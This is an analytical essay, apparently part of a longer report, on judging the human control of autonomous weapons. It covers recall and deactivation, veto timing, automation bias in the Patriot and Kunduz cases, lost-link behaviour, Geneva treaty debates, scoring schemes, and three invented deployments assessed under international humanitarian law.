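Even without agreed numbers, the assessor can insist that the user write down numbers for each mission and give reasons for them. The record should contain the time of the last observation, the time by which the weapon must be safe, the expected rate of civilian arrivals and how the staff estimated it. It should also state the maximum number of engagements for the whole attack and any event that ends the permission early. For the radar site, the entry could be as short as "photograph 9:50, safe by 9:56, one strike",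 with a note of the six hours of observation that support it.

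## Recall, deactivation and reversibility

Suppose the commander at the radar site has written "photograph 9:50, safe by 9:56, one strike", and at 9:53 a school bus breaks down beside the radar. A strike would still comply with the target profile, the boundary, the time limit and the cap on engagements. Only recall could protect the children on the bus, and it would work only if someone saw the bus, decided in time and could still reach the weapon.

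### Three meanings of reversibility

An officer who calls a weapon's use reversible may mean that the user can stop the mission before it does harm, that someone can make the weapon safe afterwards, or that the attacker can undo the effect.

Attackers can undo the effects of some jamming and cyber operations. When soldiers switch off a jammer, the enemy's radios work again, and an attacker who has locked a railway's computers may be able to unlock them. But the consequences can still be permanent, as when a patient dies because jamming kept an ambulance service off the air for twenty minutes. Nobody can undo a killing, so users of lethal weapons have to rely on recalling the weapon or making it safe.

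Recall protects people near the target during the mission, while making the weapon safe protects anyone who finds it later. A drone with a reliable self-destruct mechanism but no radio link will not lie armed in a field for years, but nobody can call it off if a school bus approaches the target. A drone with a good link may abort on command and then crash with a live warhead.

Drafts at the Geneva talks tended to treat recall and deactivation as interchangeable. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS would have accepted a weapon with either. According to the United Nations transcript, China's delegate wanted developers to build in both capabilities, but only "as needed". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the final session, urged governments to keep the ability to "deactivate or neutralize"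 the weapon. Whatever the wording, an assessor should ask separately whether the weapon can be recalled and whether it can be deactivated.

Before launch, planners also need to choose where an aborted weapon will come down and check that the area is empty. A drone that pulls out of a dive may have too little fuel to get home, and if it destroys itself over a market, the fragments will fall on the shoppers.

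### The timing test

A supervisor can stop a strike only if there is enough time to notice the problem, decide what to do and send the order, and for the weapon to respond:

noticing + deciding + sending + response < time remaining before impact

In a hypothetical case, a drone picks out a lorry carrying evacuees and dives, with 10 seconds until impact. The supervisor, who is watching several screens, needs 8 seconds to notice the evacuees and 6 to decide. The order takes 2 seconds to travel through a relay, and the drone needs 1 second to turn away. Aborting would therefore take 17 seconds, so the supervisor cannot stop the strike in time, even with an abort button, a working link and training.

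Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, repeat the familiar point that pressing a button without understanding is not acceptable control. This supervisor understands the situation, but seven seconds too late to affect anything.

Faster electronics alone would not make this veto work, because noticing and deciding would still take 14 seconds even if the order and the response took no time. An alert that marks people on the screen might cut noticing to 2 seconds and the total to 11, which is still too slow. If the army also tells supervisors to abort whenever they are in doubt, deciding might fall to 2 seconds and the total to 7, but supervisors will then call off some lawful strikes. The designers could instead make the drone circle for 15 seconds after picking a target, which would leave 25 seconds for a veto, although the target may drive away or the enemy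 may shoot the drone down.

Even the improved veto fails if a problem appears too late. If the response takes 7 seconds, nobody can stop the strike in the last 7 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 54 kilometres an hour covers 105 metres in that time. If the warhead throws fragments 50 metres, any car within 155 metres of the impact point at the last chance to abort could be in danger when the warhead hits. With a 17-second response, the distance is 305 metres and the area is almost four times as large. The user can't rely on the veto to protect people in this area, and has to know by other means that it is clear.

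The assessor should judge a veto by the supervisor's slow responses, not the average. If a supervisor usually responds in 7 seconds but takes 12 one time in ten, the veto will come too late for one in ten 10-second dives. Delays are more likely when one person supervises several drones. Suppose two drones dive at once and the supervisor needs 4 seconds to notice and decide about each. The order to the second drone must wait until the supervisor has dealt with the first, so it arrives after 11 seconds (4 for the first drone plus the usual 7 for the second), which is too late. A supervisor who can stop one drone may therefore be unable to stop a second that dives at the same time.

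The same delays can keep people from halting an attack in time even when they control the weapon directly. In 2015 American forces mistakenly attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. General John Campbell, then the commander of American forces there, told reporters that November that the aircraft began firing at 2:08 in the morning and that the organisation reached an American officer by telephone at 2:20. By his account, the headquarters did not realise the mistake until 2:37, after the aircraft had stopped firing. The crew on board could have ceased fire at once, but the delay arose on the ground, between the telephone call and someone understanding what it meant. An assessor who times only the radio signal will miss such delays.

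### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose crew can let it engage automatically or take control themselves. Two mistaken shootings in the 2003 Iraq War show that a veto can fail even when there is time to use it.

On 23 March a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad because they were based on such missiles worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. The crew sent an electronic identification request and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United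 States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

The crew had about one minute to decide, which would be ample in the invented case, where the whole sequence took 17 seconds. But the board found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew's training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

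The crew decided to fire, so this was not strictly an autonomous engagement. It is still strong evidence about supervision, because the crew had a real chance to refuse but almost no information that would have led them to do so.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the Patriot had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

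In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, and thought this suited a heavy missile attack better than the war that took place. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the coalition had some sixty Patriot units, so there were millions of chances for a radar to misidentify a friendly aircraft as a threat. Two shootings of friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same war. When real targets are rare, even a tiny error rate per aircraft can make mistakes a large share of all engagements.

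The task force recommended more operator involvement. That will not always help, because people under pressure can misread a situation without any prompting from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, attributes this to commanders being overloaded by several threats at once. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the American defence think tank CNAS, he suggests that better automation for combining data might have prevented it. He may be right, but software that helps a crew understand what is in the air is different from software that fires weapons. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked that help in understanding what was in the air.

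### Why supervisors defer to the machine

Automation bias has two forms. Supervisors may overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it, or follow the machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that flagged events and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, while the aid was usually right but occasionally failed. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

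The students were not soldiers, and nobody's life depended on their answers, so an assessor should not apply these percentages directly to a weapon. But related experiments found the same kinds of error among professional pilots. The comparison with the unaided group is the strongest part of the evidence, because it shows that the events were easy to notice and that the aid made people worse at noticing them.

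Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later tested a military version of the problem on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the AI system. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make some supervisors trust the system too readily. However, the participants were members of the public, and weapon crews may respond differently after months of practice with a particular system.

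A veto may prevent fewer wrong strikes than a looser target profile adds, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a drone wrongly selects 1 target in 100, and its supervisor accepts 65 per cent of the wrong selections, as the students did. The veto would reduce wrong strikes from 1 to 0.65 per 100 selections. If the army loosens the target profile because it relies on the veto, and wrong selections double, the drone will make 1.3 wrong strikes per 100 selections, more than it did with the original profile and no supervisor.

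The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS recommended interfaces that people can understand. Some measures against automation bias are simple. The screen can show the camera image beside the label, so that the supervisor sees the lorry's passengers as well as the words "army lorry". Instructors can insert false targets during exercises to get supervisors used to finding errors. An army could also have supervisors make their own identification before they see the machine's. This should reduce the bias, but it adds several seconds, which might leave too little time for a veto in a ten-second dive.

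Supervisors can also stop a weapon when it should fire. A ship's crew that distrusts its defensive gun may switch it off while a real missile is approaching. Tests should therefore count both the wrong strikes and the correct strikes that supervisors stop.

### When the radio link fails

An enemy who cannot shoot down a drone may still be able to jam its radio, so designers have to decide in advance what the drone will do if it loses contact with its operator.

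| Behaviour | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Ends the search and saves the drone | It may carry a live warhead over friendly troops, or get lost if the enemy also jams satellite navigation |
| Self-destruct | Ends the danger quickly, if the mechanism works | Fragments may hit people below |
| Loiter until the link returns | Gives the supervisor another chance | Fuel runs low and the information gets older |
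| Continue | Jamming does not save the target | Nobody can stop the attack |

None of these options is safest everywhere. Self-destruction is a good choice over open sea but a poor one over a refugee camp. Returning is sensible if the route home is clear and the drone disarms itself first. A drone over a town might do better to fly to an empty field that its user chose in advance and self-destruct there.

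Loitering is safe only if the drone cannot attack while it waits and must get new permission before it resumes the attack. Suppose the link drops six minutes after the photograph of the radar site, where civilians enter once every two hours on average. If the drone circles for twenty minutes and then resumes the attack by itself, the photograph is 26 minutes old, and the chance that a civilian has entered since it was taken has risen from 5 to 19 per cent.

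Links also often drop for a second or two, and a drone that destroyed itself at every interruption would be useless. Designers therefore allow a waiting period before the drone treats the link as lost. If that period is 30 seconds and a dive takes 10, the drone could select a target and strike it before its lost-link behaviour begins. The drone should not be able to start an attack during the waiting period.

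The adequacy of a recall mechanism depends heavily on what the weapon does when it loses contact with its supervisor. Under a veto, the weapon attacks unless it receives an order to stop, so if the link is jammed, the attack goes ahead. Alternatively, the weapon can run on a permission that expires. The supervisor's station sends a signal every few seconds, and the weapon may attack only while it keeps receiving that signal, so jamming stops the attack. The weapon is still autonomous if the signal permits the search in general rather than approving each target. Both designs need a protected link, because an enemy who can forge the signal could stop the weapon or keep it going.

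Armies have reason to dislike permission that expires when a weapon loses contact, because the enemy can then stop an attack with a jammer. For that reason, builders of some drones in Ukraine have chosen to let them continue after losing contact. China's delegate told the Geneva talks that some small weapons deactivate automatically once disconnected, so the safer behaviour is technically possible even on small systems. Whether an army can accept that behaviour depends on how much jamming it faces and what else it could use.

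The American military faced this choice with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt missile launchers. According to CNAS, it could fly out about 110 kilometres and search 160 square kilometres. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong targets, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to attack. The decision, which Work presents as proof of American caution, also shows that the military doubted whether an area limit and a target profile were enough for a long search without recall.

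Link failures reduce the value of supervision further. If the link is down 30 per cent of the time and the supervisor stops 35 per cent of wrong selections when it is up, the supervisor stops only about a quarter of all wrong selections. The real share may be lower, because the link is likely to fail most often where friendly and enemy vehicles are hardest to tell apart.

If the weapon continues after losing its link, its other limits have to be adequate on their own. The user should assess the mission as though nobody could recall the weapon, because the enemy can cut the link at any time.

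### The dispute over control during operation

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the attack is unlawful. The same article imposes a duty of constant care, which counts against reading "becomes apparent" so narrowly that an army could avoid the obligation by not giving the supervisor a camera feed. Neither provision states how long before impact a person must still be able to intervene.

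At the Geneva talks in September 2026, Ireland proposed that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. The delegate argued that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and a person would have neither the time nor the mental capacity to intervene meaningfully.

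Norway's delegate read the proposal differently. If the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that point, but they need not control the weapon constantly. In its own version, Norway stated explicitly that constant direct control was unnecessary and asked for the capacity to act "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

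Singapore is right about a single shot. If a missile will hit the ship in ten seconds and the crew needs 17 to stop the gun, nobody can usefully supervise that engagement. But the operation is longer than one engagement. Suppose the gun starts firing at a line of friendly aircraft, one every three seconds, and would engage twelve if nobody stopped it. A crew that needs 17 seconds from the first shot could not prevent the first six engagements, but it could prevent the other six, so the ability to stop the gun is still worth having.

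Norway's reading is therefore the better one, but it means the law may require a judgment at a moment when nobody can act on it, for example when an airliner appears in the gun's path three seconds before firing. The user has to deal with that danger earlier, by keeping the gun off when airliners are due or fitting a reliable check that blocks its fire. If neither is possible, the user should not activate the gun there. The Patriot inquiries support this. The most useful decision was probably whether to run such an automatic procedure in a sky full of friendly aircraft, rather than the one the Patriot crew made in the minute before they fired on the Tornado.

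Finland's delegate also objected that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack. She added that an autonomous weapon's own software can still abort it at any stage. That would be valuable if, say, a drone lost sight of its target in the last two seconds and turned away. It is weak protection against mistaken identity, because the software that aborts the strike may be the same software that mistook a bus for an army lorry.

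Pakistan's delegate distinguished the care a commander takes before launch from the ability to stop the weapon afterwards. If the rules required only care, a diligent commander could satisfy them even with no means of stopping the weapon. Sri Lanka's delegate went further and opposed "indirect" control, which in her view allows machines to attack without real-time supervision. She accepted, however, that practical operations might need a compromise.

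In response to Irish concerns about the long periods that might pass between a human judgment and its effects, the United States proposed adding measures, where feasible, for monitoring a weapon and for calling off, pausing or redirecting its engagements. Including pausing and redirecting is useful, but the American delegate also argued that intervention is sometimes not feasible. An army that chose a drone without a radio link to save money could then claim that recalling it was not feasible. Any test of feasibility should therefore consider the choice of weapon as well as what the operator can do once it is flying.

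Work makes the strongest case against a general requirement. His example is an American munition that releases 40 submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each submunition finds its own target within seconds, and supervising every one would take 40 operators. He warns that a rule requiring such supervision might push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more damage to their surroundings.

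The example is sound but limited. A person has already selected that group of vehicles, and the submunitions search for only a few seconds, so the situation has little time to change. An operator could also cancel the strike before the munition releases them. A drone that searches for an hour leaves far more time for events to make the commander's judgment out of date, and it needs one supervisor rather than forty. Work accepts that designers can, where feasible and valuable, include points at which a person checks the weapon's progress and decides whether it should stop, continue or change its plan.

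Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a more general criticism in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that the usual idea of human control assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who manage every detail. They would build instead on mission command, in which commanders give subordinates an aim and limits and trust them to choose the method. This describes well how armies work, and it suits navigation or reconnaissance, but it is less convincing for recall. A lieutenant out of radio contact can see that the enemy has surrendered and stop firing without an order, but a drone whose target profile contains only heat and outline can't recognise the surrender. Hepworth and colleagues accept that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

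The governments did not settle whether a user needs any ability to intervene when the mission lasts long enough for the facts to change. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record before adoption that the elements should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of use. Few of the delegations that wanted stronger wording had asked for such control.

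### Evidence that recall works

An army can test a supervisor's veto by running the mission with dummy warheads while testers secretly set up situations that will cause mistakes, such as a civilian van that the software will take for a target. The testers record when the mistake first became visible, when the supervisor noticed it, when the supervisor sent the order to abort and when the drone turned away. Each supervisor should oversee as many drones in the drills as in combat, and some drills should come at the end of a long shift.

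Sixty independent drills of the veto without a failure would support a failure rate of no more than about 5 per cent, by the 3/*n* rule, but only under the conditions drilled. If the testers never jammed the link, the drills are no evidence that the veto would work under jamming. Separate trials have to show what the drone does when its link drops during the flight out, the search and the dive.

The assessor should count a veto as a safeguard only as far as such trials support it. If the army has no timings, or the time available is shorter than the time required, the assessor should judge the mission as if there were no supervisor. For the aircraft over the radar site, the assessor should ask whether the commander could justify the launch knowing that nobody could stop the strike if a bus arrived at 9:53.

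## Reaching and revising a verdict

An assessor seldom finds that a weapon's limits are all good or all bad. A drone may have a narrow target profile and an empty search area but no radio link. The verdict can then depend on how the assessor combines the findings, because they have to decide whether the first two make up for the lack of a radio link.

### Three ways to combine the findings

One method sets a minimum for every criterion and rejects the deployment if it misses any of them. This stops an army from using good results on some criteria to hide a dangerous weakness on another. The ICRC's delegate came close to this method in Geneva by arguing that every listed measure is required for every autonomous weapon. But a uniform minimum can produce odd verdicts. If a crew must always have time to veto each shot, a ship's missile defence fails, even though in open sea it endangers almost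 nobody except the attacker.

Another method lets a strength offset a weakness, so using a weapon only in empty desert can make up for a missing radio link. This is closer to how limits work in practice, because several of them reduce the same risk. But a long list of strengths can be used to excuse almost any weakness.

*An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017), written for Swiss defence procurement, offers a cautious version. Assessors rate each criterion green if the system reliably meets it, red if it doesn't, amber if there is considerable doubt, and grey if the criterion doesn't apply. They may give some criteria more weight. There is no pass mark, but the more red and amber ratings a system gets, the more justification its buyers need. The ratings show every weakness. However, amber covers both a system that probably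 fails and one that nobody can measure properly, which need different responses. Christen and colleagues also accept that a legal review, unlike their schema, has to end in a clear answer.

The requirements can instead vary by type of use, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* They think a Dutch proposal to rely on control at the planning stage is too permissive for weapons that look for targets of opportunity, and that requiring the same strict control over every weapon would ban some defensive systems without good reason. They adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

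| Level | Who selects the target | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | A person, from a program's suggestions | Chooses which target to attack |
| L3 | A program | Must approve before the attack |
| L4 | A program | Supervises and can abort |
| L5 | A program | Nothing after activation |

Only L4 and L5 are autonomous in the sense used here. Amoroso and Tamburrini require L1 or L2 by default, but governments could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules based on the mission, its location and how the weapon works. L3 may be enough if people have already located and mapped the targets, and L4 may be enough if the weapon only defends against incoming shells and missiles. Loitering, machine learning and swarming are reasons to require L1 or L2. L5 is unacceptable unless the limits on space and time are so tight that every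 targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person.

Amoroso and Tamburrini test that last condition on the British Brimstone missile. If an operator fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks, a person has chosen the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. But if the operator only draws a "kill box" for the missiles to search, the missiles select the targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it. They note that an early Brimstone, which worked only in autonomous mode, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person pick the target by laser. This shows that a military user also had doubts, although rules of engagement are often stricter than the law.

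Rules by type of use tell commanders in advance what they may do, and governments can negotiate them one at a time. But a category can leave out facts that matter. A ship's defensive gun falls into the same category in mid-ocean as in a harbour full of ferries, where it puts more civilians at risk. Amoroso and Tamburrini also admit in a footnote that some defensive systems have to react faster than a person can, so a gun could satisfy L4 with a veto that nobody has time to use.

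### A weighted score for human control

Offsetting would look more rigorous if assessors scored every finding and added up the scores. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) does this for human control over software that chooses its own targets and actions in a cyber attack. It scores each system from 0 to 1 on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | What earns a score of 1 |
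|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | The state has studied the system's behaviour across its whole range of intended use |
| Predict | 0.25 | The state can list the targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | A designated operator can abort at any time |
| Time | 0.10 | Hours or more pass between seeing an action and its becoming irreversible |
| Audit | 0.10 | An outside body can review a log of every action |

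The total is each score multiplied by its weight, added together. The pass mark depends on the target:

pass mark = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/*R*)

π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15. The pass mark is 0.875 if π is 0.85 and rises to 0.98 if the target is certainly civilian.

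The weights are the least well-supported part. Nayak and colleagues write that they "found no published elicitation of relative weights" for these dimensions, and call the 0.30 for Override a design choice. They cite research in which several panels often picked human control, predictability and accountability as important values, but this doesn't show how much each value should count relative to the others. Small changes in the weights can change which system scores higher. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on Predict and 0.5 on Override, another scores the reverse, and their other scores are the same. The system with the better override wins by 0.02 with these weights, but would lose by 0.02 if the two weights were swapped.

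A weighted total can hide a low score on one dimension, and better weights would not fix this. In Nayak and colleagues' own counterexample, a system that scores 1 on four dimensions and only 0.60 on Override passes with a total of 0.88, although by their reasoning it needs about 0.93 on Override. They therefore tell assessors to check each dimension separately as well. But a system that meets the minimum on every dimension always reaches the pass mark, so the total adds nothing to the decision. The formula also gives the wrong result for a target that is certainly civilian. A system with perfect control would score 1 and clear the 0.98 pass mark for such a target, yet the law forbids attacking a hospital used only as a hospital, however good the attacker's control.

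The paper scored eleven documented operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states, including Stuxnet and NotPetya, and the totals ranged from 0.19 to 0.66. An invented defensive system scored 0.91, above the pass mark of 0.875. When three copies of a language model rated the same cases independently, they gave the invented system 0.80 to 0.82, so the only system that had passed now failed. The finding that the real operations fail is more robust, since every score could rise by 0.2 without any of them passing. However, the scorers used the lower value wherever public reports lacked information. This made the negative finding easier to reach, although the paper describes it as working against that finding.

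An assessor of drones can use the written descriptions of what earns each score, but would do better to leave out the total score. The descriptions make people say what evidence they are relying on.

### The SIPRI exercise of 2024

The 22 experts in SIPRI's January 2024 exercise met for two days in Stockholm. Bruun reports that they included military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, as well as people from universities, campaign groups and the ICRC. They discussed each invented weapon in two rounds. In the first, which imitated a weapon review, they considered whether anything about the design or intended use was off-limits. In the second, they received a particular mission and listed the restrictions it needed.

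The organizers varied the type of target, the presence of civilians, the weapon's accuracy and its use of machine learning. One drone hunted tanks or pick-up trucks. A smaller one attacked soldiers in trenches, and its variants looked for named senior officers or for civilians taking part in the fighting.

Most of the experts accepted the tank-hunting drone where there were no civilians, but all of them rejected the one that would infer from a civilian's weapon and body language whether they meant to fight. The experts broadly opposed weapons that keep learning to recognise targets after activation, and broadly agreed that an accuracy of 50 per cent or less would probably make a weapon indiscriminate everywhere.

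The experts were evenly split over the trench-clearing drone. Opponents thought it too likely to kill soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Supporters replied that the user makes that judgment when activating the drone and that the law allows some delay before the strike, provided the limits on area and time are very strict. A machine-learning upgrade raised the tank-hunting drone's accuracy from 85 to 95 per cent, but about half of the experts considered machine learning unacceptable because users would understand the drone less well. The other half thought tight limits could compensate for this.

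Many experts called 85 per cent accuracy too low for any use. Others asked how the drone failed, since hitting bare ground is much less dangerous than mistaking a bus for a tank. That was the better question, because the accuracy figure didn't distinguish between those errors. The organizers had specified that accuracy fell to 65 per cent in cluttered surroundings.

The target, the surroundings and the weapon itself can each be unpredictable, and most of the experts found a deployment problematic when more than one of them was. That combination is a useful warning sign, but counting the unpredictable factors is a poor way to reach a verdict, because it treats slight uncertainty about the surroundings the same as almost complete ignorance of them.

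The exercise can't show which verdicts were right, and Bruun acknowledges that the participants, mostly lawyers, often mentioned ethical objections without explaining them. But she found that experts who started from ethics tended to favour absolute limits, while those who judged the law by its results preferred to assess each case. No formula for combining findings will settle that difference. SIPRI's forms sensibly let the experts record legal, ethical, operational and policy objections separately. An assessor can do the same, so that nobody mistakes a moral objection for a finding that a launch is illegal.

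Anyone who wants to repeat such an exercise can now also use *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), which provides scenarios for legal reviews, mission planning and the training of legal advisers. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), it has 43 scenarios, set on land, at sea and in the air. They cover wars between states and civil wars, and each comes with legal questions but no answers. UNIDIR ran four workshops with them during the final Geneva session, according to the programme published by UNODA. Because the scenarios come without answers, an army cannot use them to check whether its verdict is correct, but it can give the same scenario to two teams and see whether its method leads them to the same verdict.

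### When a strength makes up for a weakness

Some minimums should hold in every case, however accurate or fast the weapon is. The user must be able to foresee and limit its effects, because the law requires it, and a named person must answer for the decision. Without evidence of how the weapon behaves in the conditions of use, the assessor must assume that it behaves badly.

Above those minimums, a strength can make up for a weakness if it prevents the same harm. Using the weapon only in empty seas can make up for a slow human veto, because both measures protect people whom the weapon might mistake for a target. A complete flight log can't make up for a slow veto, because investigators can use it only after those people have been killed.

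A strong limit that compensates for a weak one must also keep working in the conditions that expose the weakness. Suppose a planner accepts a poor target profile because a supervisor will watch the video. If the enemy jams the video link, the poor profile is the only limit left. A physical barrier that keeps civilian traffic out would still work during the jamming.

The type of use can then set the starting presumption. An assessor can presume that missile defence at sea is acceptable and that a drone hunting vehicles in a town is not, and then ask what would overturn each presumption. This keeps much of the clarity of Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules without letting the type of use alone decide the verdict.

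### Three deployments

The three cases below are invented, and the table gives the limits and the evidence that each commander has.

| | Ship's gun | Radar-hunting munition | Anti-vehicle drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Objects on a collision path at 200 metres a second or more | The signal of one model of air-defence radar | The heat and outline of army lorries |
| Trials | 600 passes by aircraft and boats, none attacked | 300 encounters with civilian transmitters, none attacked | 1% false matches, measured in open country |
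| Area | Two kilometres around the ship, in open sea | A plain of 100 square kilometres with two people per square kilometre | A suburb of six square kilometres with 1,200 similar civilian vehicles |
| Time | Six-hour watch | 40 minutes from the last look | Three hours |
| Engagements | At most 20 | One | Eight drones, one strike each |
| Recall | The crew can switch the gun off | None, but it destroys itself after 40 minutes | None |

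The trials of the ship's gun support a wrong-engagement rate of at most 0.5 per cent. If a civilian aircraft comes within two kilometres once in fifty watches, the gun would fire at a civilian aircraft no more than about once in 10,000 watches. An incoming missile is military by nature. It has no crew, so the dignity objection has little force. The captain knows what the gun will fire at and can answer for switching it on. The likely alternative, a crew aiming by hand, would stop fewer missiles.

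Recall is the weak point because a missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, too fast for anyone to judge each shot. The nearly empty sky makes up for this where civilians are concerned, but it doesn't protect the ship's own helicopter, which will certainly come close. The crew must therefore switch the gun off before the helicopter returns. The cap of 20 engagements limits the damage if something goes wrong and still leaves room for the twelve missiles in the largest salvo the captain expects. With the rule about the helicopter, the limits are adequate.

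If the captain extends the time limit from six hours to 24, the chance of firing at a civilian aircraft rises to about one in 2,500, but the radar keeps the crew up to date on the facts behind the decision. The verdict stays the same as long as fresh crews take over the watch.

The radar-hunting munition has a good target profile because few civilian objects transmit signals like those of the radars it hunts. The planners have found one such object on the plain, a weather station, and have put it on the no-strike list along with a clinic. Spoofed satellite signals could defeat that list, but the target profile doesn't depend on satellites. The clinic transmits nothing that would attract the munition, and the trials support a false-match rate below 1 per cent for transmitters like the weather station's. The target profile therefore compensates for the weak boundary.

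Observers have watched the known radar sites for 40 hours without seeing a civilian, and a reconnaissance drone photographs the sites as the munition arms itself. This evidence supports an estimate of no more than about a 5 per cent risk that a civilian enters a given site during the search. If a mobile radar appears somewhere nobody has watched, an average of 0.016 civilians would be within the warhead's 50-metre danger radius.

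Nobody can call the munition off if a bus arrives. The limits are adequate, though only narrowly, for a radar that protects enemy forces from an air raid due that night. If the radar were a spare that the enemy seldom used, even a 5 per cent risk would be hard to justify. The commander has seen the sites and knows the risks, and so can answer for the decision. The munition selects equipment, but it may kill the radar's crew, so some of the moral objection remains. A bombing raid would probably endanger more people on the ground, as well as the pilots.

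The methods disagree on this case. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably reject the munition because it loiters and no person takes part after activation. The ICRC would accept the choice of target. But according to Persi Paoli and colleagues' summary of its position, it recommends using such weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and this plain has both. The assessor should record that the launch passes the legal test on these facts but does not meet the ICRC's recommendations.

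Now suppose the commander lets the munition search for four hours. The 40 hours of observation support only an upper bound of 26 per cent on the risk that a civilian has entered a given site, and lowering that bound to 5 per cent would take about 234 hours of observation with no civilians seen. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires feasible precautions, so this single change reverses the verdict to inadequate if the commander could feasibly run six 40-minute searches instead, with new photographs before each.

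Suppose twelve army lorries are hiding in the suburb and each anti-vehicle drone recognises 90 per cent of the army lorries it sees. A search of the whole suburb would then produce about 11 correct matches and 12 false ones. Since just over half of the matches would be false, about four of the eight strikes would hit civilian vehicles. This estimate is optimistic because the testers measured the false-match rate in open country. If the suburb has 3,000 people per square kilometre, about 24 people would be within 50 metres of an average explosion, though walls would shelter many of them.

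The limits are clearly inadequate. The commander cannot direct the attack at military objectives or stop it. Signing the order would make someone formally accountable, but that person could not say which vehicles the drones would hit. The cap of eight strikes limits the total harm without making any one strike more likely to be lawful. Soldiers with guided missiles would be safer because they could see the lorries before firing. All three methods of combining findings lead to the same verdict.

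The plan would still be inadequate if the search were cut from three hours to 15 minutes. A drone that covers 50 square kilometres an hour could search the whole suburb twice in that time. Even with a one-minute limit, just over half of any strikes would be wrong on average, because that share depends on which vehicles fit the profile, not on how long the search lasts.

A different target profile would help more. If the enemy had twelve tanks in the suburb instead of lorries, and the drones mistook only 0.01 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks, about 1 per cent of strikes would hit the wrong vehicle. To support the 0.01 per cent figure, testers would need roughly 30,000 encounters with civilian vehicles without a false match. The explosions would still endanger people nearby, and nobody could call off a strike. The army would do better to find a way for a person to approve each target.

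### Who judges, and when

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers the first judgment. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers and engineers usually make this judgment years before anyone knows where the weapon will be used. They can examine the sensor, the trial results and the timer, but they cannot know how many civilians will be near a target, such as farm workers near a radar site.

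A useful review states which uses of a weapon the reviewers approve and which they forbid, as the words "in some or all circumstances" in Article 36 allow. Reviewers could approve the radar-hunting munition with one software version, against one type of radar and below a maximum population density, and forbid the anti-vehicle drones in built-up areas. Article 36 does not bind states outside the Protocol, and it is disputed whether customary law requires them to hold such reviews. For cyber weapons, Nayak and colleagues want every review panel to include outside experts and to deposit its findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon being ready for use. Many governments would object that this exposes military secrets.

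The commander and a legal adviser make the next judgment when they plan the mission. They know the place, the hour and the value of the target, so they can set the boundary, the time limit and the number of strikes. They may tighten the reviewers' conditions but shouldn't loosen them. If the reviewers approved the munition only for sparsely populated land, a commander who wants to use it beside a town has to go back to them.

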